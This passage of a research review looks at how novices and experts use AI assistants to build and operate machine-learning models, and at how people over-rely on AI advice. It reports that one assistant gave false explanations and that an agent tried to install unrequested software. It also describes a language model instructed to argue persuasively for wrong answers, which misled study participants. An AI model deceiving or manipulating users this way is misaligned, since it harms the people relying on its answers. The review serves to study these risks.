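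The researchers designed a chat helper called Newton to address these difficulties. It offered a clickable checklist of steps, answers to questions at any time, documentation next to the user's work, and code that the user could insert with one click. It also suggested ways to complete a question as the user typed, but most people switched this off. Newton looked like software, but one of the researchers was sending the replies, mostly from a script of 110 messages. This is a common way to test a design before building the technology, but it makes the results hard to apply to a language model, because a human expert is less likely to invent an answer and much slower. Some participants grew impatient, clicked on other options while they waited, and lost track of the conversation.

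Twelve people tried to build two models from heart-disease data, with 25 minutes for each. They used the assistant Newton for one and anything they could find online for the other. Four people finished both models, two finished only the one they built with Newton, and six finished neither. The evidence that Newton helped people finish therefore comes from only two people. If Newton made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that both of their results would favour it.

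Difficulty ratings changed much more. Participants rated the work significantly less challenging with Newton in all five areas, whether or not they finished. Half of them failed with Newton, so a beginner can evidently find a task easier without completing it. But some of the drop in ratings reflected real progress. One participant never managed to load the data without Newton, but got as far as preparing it with Newton.

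Newton caught one participant's mistake but missed another's. The first participant wanted to rescale the data before converting its categories into numbers. Newton offered a choice that put the steps in a workable order, and the participant finished. The second decided to delete all the zero values without checking whether they were valid, and asked for code to do it. Newton supplied the code, even though a human expert was writing its replies. The zeros were legitimate, and the task couldn't be completed correctly without them.

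One participant who did finish was still unsure how to interpret the results.

### Judging a model by one number

Yang and colleagues saw the same difficulty before chat assistants could build models. They interviewed 14 people without a degree in machine learning or a related subject who were building models for their own purposes, and 10 professional consultants. They also surveyed another 98 non-experts, only one of whom had no programming skills. These people could already do what CoAutoML does for its users, so their experience is a good guide to what happens once people can get the code to run.

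Almost all the beginners treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success. Some deployed a model as soon as its accuracy looked good, without considering bias or overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training data and does worse on new cases. When a model stopped improving, they usually added more data, and none had ever tried removing an input. They also trusted their results more than the consultants did.

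The consultants spent up to two months deciding which problem to solve, including asking how people would use the predictions and whether a simpler analysis would do. Non-experts tended to write down the output they wanted and start building. That was sometimes enough, as for one developer whose model recognised household sounds only in his own home, the only place he needed it.

Beginners can train a working model with a chat assistant's help, but they may still not understand the metrics used to evaluate it. Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Automation*, tested NovaClass, a tool for training text classifiers with a built-in assistant that explains each step. All 24 participants trained working models, including eight who had never trained one before. The median rating for understanding the evaluation metrics was 2.5 out of 5 among those eight, compared with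 5 among the others.

Seventeen of the 24 participants said they would deploy their models in the real world, and the most common reason was high accuracy or a high F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Only eight of the 24 were novices, so at least nine of the 17 must have trained models before, and beginners aren't the only people persuaded by a high score. One experienced participant gave the better reason that the model had not labelled any fake news articles as real, which would have been the worst kind of error.

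In another task, participants had to work out why a model was performing badly. The cause was imbalanced data, with far more examples of some categories than of others. Seventeen people identified it, and 18 were at least somewhat certain that they had. These groups may overlap only partly, so anywhere from one to seven participants could have been at least somewhat certain but wrong. Thys and colleagues don't report how many were. Participants used the assistant more than any other tool for this diagnosis, and it gave several of them false or imprecise explanations during the study.

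### Which barriers remain

These experiments suggest that an assistant can largely free users from writing code, translating between ordinary language and technical terms, and working out the order of the steps. The evidence is strongest for CoAutoML and NovaClass, where nearly everyone ended up with a model, and weaker for Newton, whose users still had to assemble and run the code themselves.

Beginners still find it hard to choose the right question, metric and test. In *What are they not telling me?* (Cinca, Costanza and colleagues, 2025), 20 novices followed a tutorial with a graphical tool that needed no programming and had no chat assistant. They struggled to choose suitable problems and algorithms, and to understand cross-validation, in which a program repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Some expected machine learning to solve hard problems and overlooked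 the dull, repetitive ones that would have suited it better. People who write code, use menus or chat with an assistant have all had similar difficulties, so a better interface alone probably won't remove them.

Choosing a question may be harder than the CoAutoML results suggest, because Starkova and Howley supplied the goal and the data. Even then, one person in 16 predicted the wrong thing. The clinician would have to decide for herself whether to predict a diagnosis within one year or five, and whether to include patients who left the clinic before anyone could diagnose them.

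A better assistant could help most with metrics and tests. CoAutoML ran on language models from 2024 and 2025, and its instructions tell the model to suggest a single metric without giving reasons. A developer could easily reverse that instruction. A current assistant could also set aside patients for a proper test and report the model's sensitivity as well as its accuracy. The clinic would still have to decide how many needless blood tests are worth one earlier diagnosis, and a clinician who has seen only an accuracy figure may not realise that this decision is needed.

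## What experienced users do differently

Experienced data scientists, unlike most beginners who build models by chat, can tell whether a model is good, so they should get more out of the same assistant. Researchers have found it hard to measure how much more, or which habits make the difference.

Most of the data comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also start training jobs and reconfigure servers. Anthropic sorted the sessions into nine kinds of work. One of these, operating software, covers deploying, configuring, running pipelines and monitoring systems. It rose from 14% to 21% of sessions over the seven months, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Machine-learning operations would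 mostly fall under operating software, but so would a lot of unrelated work, such as setting up a website.

### How Anthropic measured expertise and success

A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Nobody at Anthropic tested the users or read their transcripts. The model considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Each rating measures expertise at the specific task rather than the person's general ability. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles accounts, and who notices the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language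 is a beginner at that task.

Anthropic calls this domain expertise, but the rating also covers machine-learning and operations expertise when a task calls for them.

A model also used the transcript to rate whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. The stricter measure, verified success, also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change to the project's code) that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic then compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work on the same subject, where the work had a similar estimated price on a freelance marketplace. It also controlled for whether the user had a software-related job.

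| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Anthropic counted a session as troubled if the transcript contained clear evidence that something had gone wrong, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. It counted a troubled session as abandoned if the session failed and produced no code.

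Verified success rose by at least 13 percentage points between the novice and intermediate levels of expertise, but by no more than five between intermediate and expert. If expertise is the cause, a clinic would gain more from giving its staff a working knowledge of each other's subjects than from hiring someone with deep mastery of one.

A typical expert's prompt also led Claude to take about 12 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, compared with about five for a typical novice's. Much of that gap seems to come from what experts work on. When Anthropic controlled for the work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the version of Claude, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that would compound to roughly 40% more actions per prompt on comparable work (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% more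 in the raw figures. More actions aren't necessarily better, and the count doesn't show whether the user approved each one or let them all run automatically.

Occupation mattered less than how well users understood the problem. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, the partial success rates for the two groups were 89% and 88%. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software engineers. This may be because they are good at delegating, but Anthropic points out that they may also be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

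The model guessed people's occupations, and could do so for only about 70% of sessions. People also chose their own tasks. A lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts understands the problem better than most programmers would, so her success is weak evidence of how she would manage a programmer's work.

### Whether expertise causes the success

The expertise rating and the judgment of success both came from the same transcript, and they overlap. Asking Claude to run the tests makes a user look more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as hard evidence of success. A user who doesn't ask may get equally good code but leave no proof of it. Suppose that 60% of sessions succeed for novices and experts alike. If novices' successes leave hard evidence 25% of the time and experts' successes 55% of the time, verified success would be 15% for novices and 33% for experts.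 These rates match Anthropic's figures, even though both groups in the example succeed equally often.

Evidence of this kind can't fully explain why novices did worse, because they also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require it. They failed outright in 23% of sessions, compared with 8% or 9% for intermediate users and above. But the model that judged success could see how competent each user sounded, and users may sound more competent when a session goes smoothly.

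The figures for troubled sessions are even harder to interpret. Experts hit trouble less often, and the average value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the scale to the top, so their troubles probably involved harder problems, which should make recovery more difficult. But Anthropic's signs of trouble include the user pushing back on Claude's output, which careful experts also do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers. Users pushed back in about 46% of turns, and the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and corrects the details. An expert's session could therefore count as troubled when it was never in much danger of failing, and then count as a recovery.

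Anthropic also couldn't observe what happened after a session ended. A commit shows that the user accepted the code but not that the code was good. Baumann and colleagues could compare the code agents wrote with the code developers kept, and found that developers committed 59% of the agents' code. The share was higher, 65%, in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code. This could be because the code was better or because people checked it less closely. Code from those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves, so less scrutiny seems to be at least part of the reason.

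Transcripts also omit the work people did without an assistant, as METR (2026) noted when analyzing its own staff's sessions. Some of the experts' advantage could come from knowing what to delegate, as with OpenAI's success rates, and Anthropic's controls for subject and price would only partly account for this. Knowing what to delegate would still be a benefit of expertise, but a separate one from steering the assistant better.

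A cleaner test measures skill before anyone uses the assistant and gives everyone the same task. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) did this with 100 students. The students looked at sample applications, described them to a language model and refined the results without seeing the code, and a person scored what they produced. Success correlated at 0.39 with scores on a computer science test and at 0.29 with writing skill. Taken separately, these correspond to about 15% and 8% of the variation in success between students. The correlation with computer science scores remained after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability.

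Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, got a different result. They gave 54 computer science students a quiz on web programming, then had each build a variant of noughts and crosses. They randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Quiz scores predicted how well the games worked for chatbot users but not for agent users, nearly all of whom did well. But agent users with low quiz scores were less able to say what parts of their own code did and what would happen if it changed.

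The two experiments may have produced different results because they differed in who specified the task. Balepur and colleagues gave students a written list of requirements, which some pasted into the chat. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had students work out what an application did and describe it themselves. If this explains the difference, skill matters for getting a result mainly when users have to decide what to ask for, but it matters for understanding the result in both cases. Operators usually have to decide what to ask for themselves.

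So expertise probably causes some of the success that Anthropic observed. The size of the effect is much less certain, and neither experiment involved people running a live system.

### Supplying what the assistant cannot know

In *Challenges in Using Conversational AI for Data Science*, Chopra, Singha and colleagues (2025) watched 14 professional data scientists use ChatGPT on records of emergency calls in New York, and interviewed them about it. The participants had a median of five years' experience. They converted dates, split a column of text, chose which columns would help predict response times, and drew a chart.

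Participants spent 64% of their time preparing prompts, 27% adapting the code they got back, and about 9% checking it. Before writing a prompt, they had to decide which column names, sample rows or summary figures to give ChatGPT, and then often write code to extract them. Choosing the columns took 47 of the 111 prompts. ChatGPT tended to give general advice until participants broke the task down or added their own knowledge. One participant told it to ignore any column with "TIME" or "ID" in its name so that it would stop suggesting timestamps as predictors. Another noticed that it had skipped standardisation, which converts columns measured on different scales to a common one.

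Experienced users still ran into some problems. The text column usually held a borough, an area code and a postcode, but some rows had no postcode. Participants typically didn't notice this, so they didn't mention it to ChatGPT, which wrote code that required all three parts. The code failed with an error, which at least exposed the problem. A change from one glucose unit to another produces no error message, and a data scientist who hasn't looked at the column could miss it as easily as a beginner.

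Adapting the code was also risky because ChatGPT kept including lines that reloaded the original data. Participants who ran them by accident sometimes overwrote their work and had to start over. In an analysis, this loses a few minutes, but on a live platform, an unnoticed extra step could replace a dataset that other people depend on.

A survey by Chopra and colleagues suggests that these difficulties were common. Of the 114 people who responded, the survey excluded 16 who had never used a language model for data science. Among the rest, 86% agreed that including information about the data led to better answers, and 59% agreed that finding the relevant information was tedious. Most expected to go back and forth to refine a prompt (92%) and to make several changes to the code (87%). They split almost evenly on whether the code was easy to verify, with 48% agreeing and 44% disagreeing.

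The participants used the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, which had no direct access to their data. An assistant connected to the clinic's storage can read the table, so much of the copying and pasting should disappear, but it still can't read information that nobody has written down. The study also had no beginners for comparison, so it shows what experienced people do but not whether beginners work differently.

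The same is true of *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), in which Huang, Reyna and colleagues studied newer agents in the autumn of 2025. They observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. Those building something new usually planned it first, either writing the plan themselves or revising the agent's draft. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, an article Schulz wrote for the company behind the code editor Cursor, likewise reports that experienced developers write more plans before coding.

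The developers then handed over the work in small pieces. Two of them had plans of 70 steps or more but never ran more than six steps at once, and the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. One described a whole feature in detail and told the agent to do only the first step. These figures are compatible with the 12 actions per prompt in Anthropic's expert sessions, because a step is something the user asks for and may take the agent many actions. For one well-specified step, an agent may have to read four files, edit two and run the tests several times.

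Developers checked the agent's work more closely when they knew the field. The nine who had it write code within their own field reviewed every change. Three working outside their field let the agent direct more of the work and did not always read its code, but they watched its decisions and tested what the program did. Two of them refused extra software that the agent tried to install. This seems a useful example for the clinic's data scientist when he has to change a server setting. He may not be able to judge the command, but he can ask what it will affect and check afterwards that predictions still arrive.

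Many of these developers preferred to keep some operations work for themselves. Eight survey responses described agents as unsuitable for deployment infrastructure, while three described them as suitable. For work that depends on business rules or knowledge of the field, 15 described them as unsuitable and two as suitable. These numbers are small, and agents have improved since the survey. Operating software has also grown as a use of agents in Anthropic's data, which suggests that people have become more willing to delegate it.

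### Misjudging the time saved

Experienced people can be wrong about whether an assistant helps them at all. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers. They worked on large, mature projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, 246 in all, and chance decided for each one whether they could use AI. The measure was

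S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

adjusted for how long the developers had expected each task to take.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a task that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

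These developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI, so they weren't bad at estimating in general. They could also ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so someone who could tell when it was useful should have lost little time by having it. Some may have accepted a slower method because it was less tiring, and some said they overused AI because they were in an experiment. But Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who reported normal use, and list over-optimism among the likely causes.

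They also point to the developers' familiarity with their projects. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better, and developers said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. ChatGPT users in the study by Chopra and colleagues also had trouble putting what they knew into the prompt. When someone already knows the solution, explaining it can take longer than carrying it out.

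This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that experts succeed more often, because Anthropic had no record of how the same people would have done without Claude. If an assistant raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 15% and an expert's from 30% to 33%, the expert still succeeds more often, but the novice gains more.

The 19% slowdown is out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on developers' speed. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the figure was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they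 had held back some tasks for that reason. If the new recruits withheld a fifth of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time for those, their overall saving would be about 13% instead of 4%. Some developers also ran several agents at once or worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

People's own estimates remain far higher than anything METR has measured. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. That would mean 67% less time per task, whereas an 18% saving is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The survey covered different people, mostly with newer tools, so part of the gap may be real. Respondents also gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, when METR asked about the value of their work, perhaps because AI makes it quick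 to do things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a data scientist might ask for six extra charts of last month's predictions, which would have taken hours to make by hand but add little value.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. AI may help less with the work they do, but METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they adjusted their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial.

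## How much people rely on the answers, and when that reliance is justified

The number of answers that the clinic's staff accept from the assistant is a poor measure of whether they believe it too readily. Suppose the assistant gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a user accepts 90 of its answers. The user gets 90 right if the ten rejected answers were all wrong, and 70 if they were all right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an adviser is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. A useful measure has to count how often people accept right advice separately from how often they accept wrong advice.

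### Two ratios and a worked example

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer each question alone, showed them the AI's advice, and let them change their answer. They count only the cases where the two disagreed at first. If both gave the same answer, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the advice or on their own judgement. The disagreements give two ratios:

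relative AI reliance = times the user switched to the right answer / times only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the user kept the right answer / times only the user was right

Both would be 1 for someone who always knew whom to believe. The table works through 100 invented decisions.

| Before the user sees the advice | Decisions | What the user then does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
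| Both are right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Only the assistant is right | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Only the user is right | 10 | Resists in 4 | 4 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. The assistant's advice raised the user's score from 60 to 78. Accepting every answer would have raised it to 80, the assistant's own score, because the user rejected six right answers and only four wrong ones. To beat the assistant, the user would have had to reject at least seven of the ten wrong answers in the last row.

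Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, and a score of 78 fails that test. The test seems too strict for a clinic because it treats all errors alike. If accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the four good rejections prevent more harm than the six bad ones cause. A needless rejection might waste half an hour, whereas accepting a wrong answer could lead to a bad model being used on patients.

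Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the first ratio and lowered the second. Reporting only the first would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

### Users with no answer of their own

Both ratios require the person to give an answer before seeing the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly makes the same assumption, that the person can first make their own prediction. A data scientist who asks why accuracy fell usually has a suspicion, but the clinician may be asking because she has no idea.

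If a user's first answer is "no idea", researchers could count it as wrong. But her relative self-reliance would then be 0/0, because it is calculated from cases where she was right and the assistant was wrong. The other reliance ratio would be the share of the assistant's right answers that she accepts, so she could score a perfect 1 by accepting every answer. Researchers could instead make her guess, but her self-reliance would then measure how stubbornly she sticks to a guess.

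A simpler measure works without a first answer:

gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The gap between the share of right answers a user accepts and the share of wrong answers they accept is 0 for someone who accepts or rejects everything, and 1 for someone who accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The user in the worked example accepts 74 of the assistant's 80 right answers (92.5%) and 16 of its 20 wrong ones (80%), so the gap is 12.5 percentage points. The gap should always be reported with both shares, because a user who accepts 30% of right answers and 17.5% of wrong ones has the same gap, but their main problem is rejecting right answers rather than accepting wrong ones.

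In ten of those 16 accepted errors, the user had already made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues reasonably leave such cases out, because the assistant didn't mislead anyone. They also point out that users may accept right answers only because they already knew them. Their ratios are better for measuring whether the assistant changed someone's mind, while the gap is better for measuring whether an operator would stop a bad action, since the action does the same damage whoever thought of it first. The choice between such measures isn't settled, and the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds that research on their validity across fields is still limited.

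Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) followed wrong advice about three times in five. They overrode it 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one.

People's own reports of how much they rely on an assistant are a poor substitute for observing their behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendation. The self-reports therefore account for about 18% of the variation between participants in how often they followed it.

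### Advisers that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people who use the same assistant repeatedly learn how far to trust it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

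The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. During the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

The third experiment gives the clearest comparison because feedback was randomly assigned. It left out the adviser that was right half the time. On the fifth question, which each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many participants gave up their correct answer after talking with the adviser.

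| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to whether people followed its advice. The ten-point difference in favour of the bad adviser could easily be chance. With feedback, people followed the adviser that had been right about three times as often.

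The adviser was wrong this time, so the 67% figure means that two-thirds of the people who had learned it was reliable gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Their relative self-reliance was 0.33, compared with 0.79 for people who had seen the adviser fail. Feedback usefully taught participants how good the adviser had been, but it didn't help them recognise a new error.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. Most of their data fit this, but in the third experiment people followed the accurate adviser 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without it. With groups of about 50, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Confirmation seems to build trust too, at least when people start out sure of their own answer.

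A beginner is more like the participants in the first two experiments, who were unsure about the fifth question. Without feedback, between 88% and 90% of them adopted the adviser's answer, whatever its record. With feedback, 95% followed the adviser that had always been right, 80% followed the one with a mixed record, and 61% followed the one that had been wrong all four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched anyway because they were nearly guessing, but the bad adviser still had considerable influence after four clear failures.

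Participants had some ability to detect bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, among people who got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser, 81% switched when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. But people who heard only false arguments were no warier of the adviser by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

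People's ability to tell true arguments from false ones also depended on how confident they were in their first answer. Across all four experiments, the model's advantage when it argued for the truth was about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject got more of its questions right at the start, but they resisted false arguments no better than anyone else. Enjoying effortful thinking helped a little.

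### How quiz questions differ from operations

The first three experiments had 671 participants, all psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth had 386 American adults with an average age of 37, and 263 of them received advice from either a language model or another participant. Everyone who received advice in the fourth experiment also got feedback, so the results without feedback come entirely from the students. Nobody earned extra money for right answers, and each participant finished in one session.

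Several differences suggest that operators would do better than these students. Operators can open a log or query a table, while the students were told not to look anything up. Operators also have more to lose and may use the same assistant for months. Finally, the quiz adviser deliberately defended false answers as persuasively as it could. An assistant that makes an unintentional mistake is more likely to hedge, contradict itself or admit the error when challenged.

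Other differences make operations harder. Every participant had answered the question before getting advice, whereas a beginner often asks the assistant first. The quiz offered two options, one of them right, whereas a fall in a model's accuracy can have many causes, sometimes several at once. Real assistants also give users much less evidence of unreliability than an adviser that is wrong every time. An assistant that is right 80% of the time has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting its first four answers right, so many users would start with the same perfect record that misled two-thirds of the students. The results probably carry over to MLOps in direction but not in size.

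People who notice errors in a language model's answers don't always trust it less. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of participants said their experience with hallucinations had left their trust in language models unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust may be justified, since some participants had been sceptical from the beginning. About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation, for example by trusting an answer fully when an error wouldn't matter and less when it had to be right.

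### How soon an operator finds out

If people need feedback to judge an assistant, the delay before the feedback arrives matters most to an operator. In machine-learning operations, that delay ranges from seconds to a year or more.

| Event | Typical delay | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| A run crashes | Seconds to hours | Something in the code, data or settings was faulty |
| The pipeline reports a test score | Minutes to hours | How well the model does on the records set aside, if the split was sound |
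| A model with leaked test data disappoints in use | Weeks or months after deployment | The test score was misleading, and so was any advice based on it |
| The true labels arrive | A year at the clinic | How accurate the model was a year ago |

A crash is especially useful feedback for an operator because it is quick and the assistant can't easily explain it away. But it reveals only errors that stop a run, and a run can finish normally after training on the wrong patients' data. A test score reveals more, and a beginner can learn from it if she knows what score to expect. She should read it from the platform's own record, because the assistant's summary isn't an independent check on the assistant's work.

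Leakage inflates a model's test score. It happens when the model has access during training to information it won't have in use. Suppose the clinic's spreadsheet has a row for each visit, and the assistant splits the rows at random into training and test data. Many patients will then appear in both, and the model can do well partly by recognising them. Or the spreadsheet may include a column for diabetes medication, which doctors fill in after the diagnosis. The model learns to predict diabetes from that column and gets an excellent score, but it is much less useful for new patients, whose column is empty.

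In such a case, the operator would be better off with no feedback. The high score appears to confirm the assistant's advice, and confirmation made students in the third experiment much more willing to give up a correct answer. An operator who has seen three excellent scores, all from the same leaky split, may accept the recommendation to deploy without looking at the columns.

Labels that arrive late are genuine but hard to learn from. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes how teams use drift as a stand-in for missing labels. Drift is an imperfect substitute, as the glucose study showed, so an assistant's reading of a drift chart can go uncorrected for months. By the time the diagnoses arrive, the clinic may have retrained the model twice and changed laboratories, which makes it hard to tell which piece of advice caused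 a problem.

Some answers are never clearly shown to be right or wrong. If a doctor puts a flagged patient on a diet and the patient stays healthy, the warning will be recorded as a false alarm, although it may have been right. An explanation of why accuracy fell may also stay untested unless somebody removes the supposed cause and checks whether accuracy recovers.

Quick feedback on easy requests can mislead users about how reliable the assistant is on other requests. Suppose a clinician makes 95 requests in a month that she can check at once, such as starting a run or listing results, and the assistant gets 98% of them right. She also asks for five explanations, which she can't check, and it gets 60% of those right. She sees an assistant that almost never fails, and she has no sign that two of the five explanations were wrong. She would need a record of how the explanations turned out to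 trust them less than the other answers, and she doesn't have one.

### What readers infer from an answer

When no feedback is available, the operator has to judge an answer by its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this by comparing the model's confidence with the reader's. The model's confidence, which chat interfaces don't usually display, is the probability it assigns internally to the answer it chose. The reader's confidence is a person's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, made after reading the question and the model's explanation.

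One measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The internal confidence of the three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) ranked such pairs correctly between 75% and 78% of the time, while readers' confidence did so 59% or 60% of the time. The models' explanations therefore gave readers very little of the information that internal confidence contained about which answers were doubtful.

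Readers were also too confident, particularly on the multiple-choice questions. For GPT-3.5's answers, the difference between their confidence and the model's accuracy averaged about 29 percentage points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic had almost exactly the same calibration error as everyone else.

Longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues had language models explain the same kind of answer at length, in a sentence or two, or not at all, and confidence rose with each increase in length. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths of the long and short explanations were 115 and 34 words. An operator should therefore give little weight to the length of an assistant's explanation of a failed run. The explanation is more useful if it includes something she can check, such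 as a column name or the time of an error.

These models are old, and the questions covered the whole range of model confidence by design, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers would probably be less overconfident with a current model simply because it is right more often. Someone who is always 90% confident is overconfident by 35 points with a model that is right 55% of the time and perfectly calibrated on average with one that is right 90% of the time, but can't pick out the errors in either case.

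Recognising that an answer is doubtful also doesn't mean that a person can correct it. Participants chose the model's answer to multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. When the wording reflected the model's own confidence, participants got better at recognising doubtful answers, but their scores didn't improve because they lacked the knowledge to correct those answers. Unlike these participants, an operator can ask a colleague, look at the data, or leave the old model running until someone has checked.

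### AI literacy and self-assessment

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, found no sign that knowing more about how AI works helped people judge it. They had 246 people in the United States solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test, with ChatGPT beside the questions. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem.

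Participants using ChatGPT solved an average of 13.0 out of 20 problems. ChatGPT probably helped, since an earlier group of 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.5, but ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Participants predicted before starting that they would solve 16.0 problems and believed afterward that they had solved 16.5, so working through the problems made their estimate slightly less accurate. Much of the error seems to have come from overestimating ChatGPT, which they thought would have solved 17.7 problems without them.

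Their confidence in individual answers was only a little more informative. It averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, and it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 62% of the time, close to the figure for readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more, so this knowledge did not protect them from misjudging their performance. But the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation and is too weak to show that learning about AI makes people noticeably worse judges. Fernandes and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second study, which offered 452 people money for accurate self-assessment.

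The questionnaire may be part of the explanation. It asked people to rate their own AI literacy, and people who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their test score. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) cites an earlier review in which 13 of 16 AI-literacy scales also relied on self-reports. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills didn't predict how well they managed their use of a chatbot or how well they did on a science task, but a workshop on AI literacy did improve how they used the chatbot. Training may well help, but a clinic shouldn't decide who can work unsupervised by asking its staff how well they understand AI.

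### Rejecting right answers

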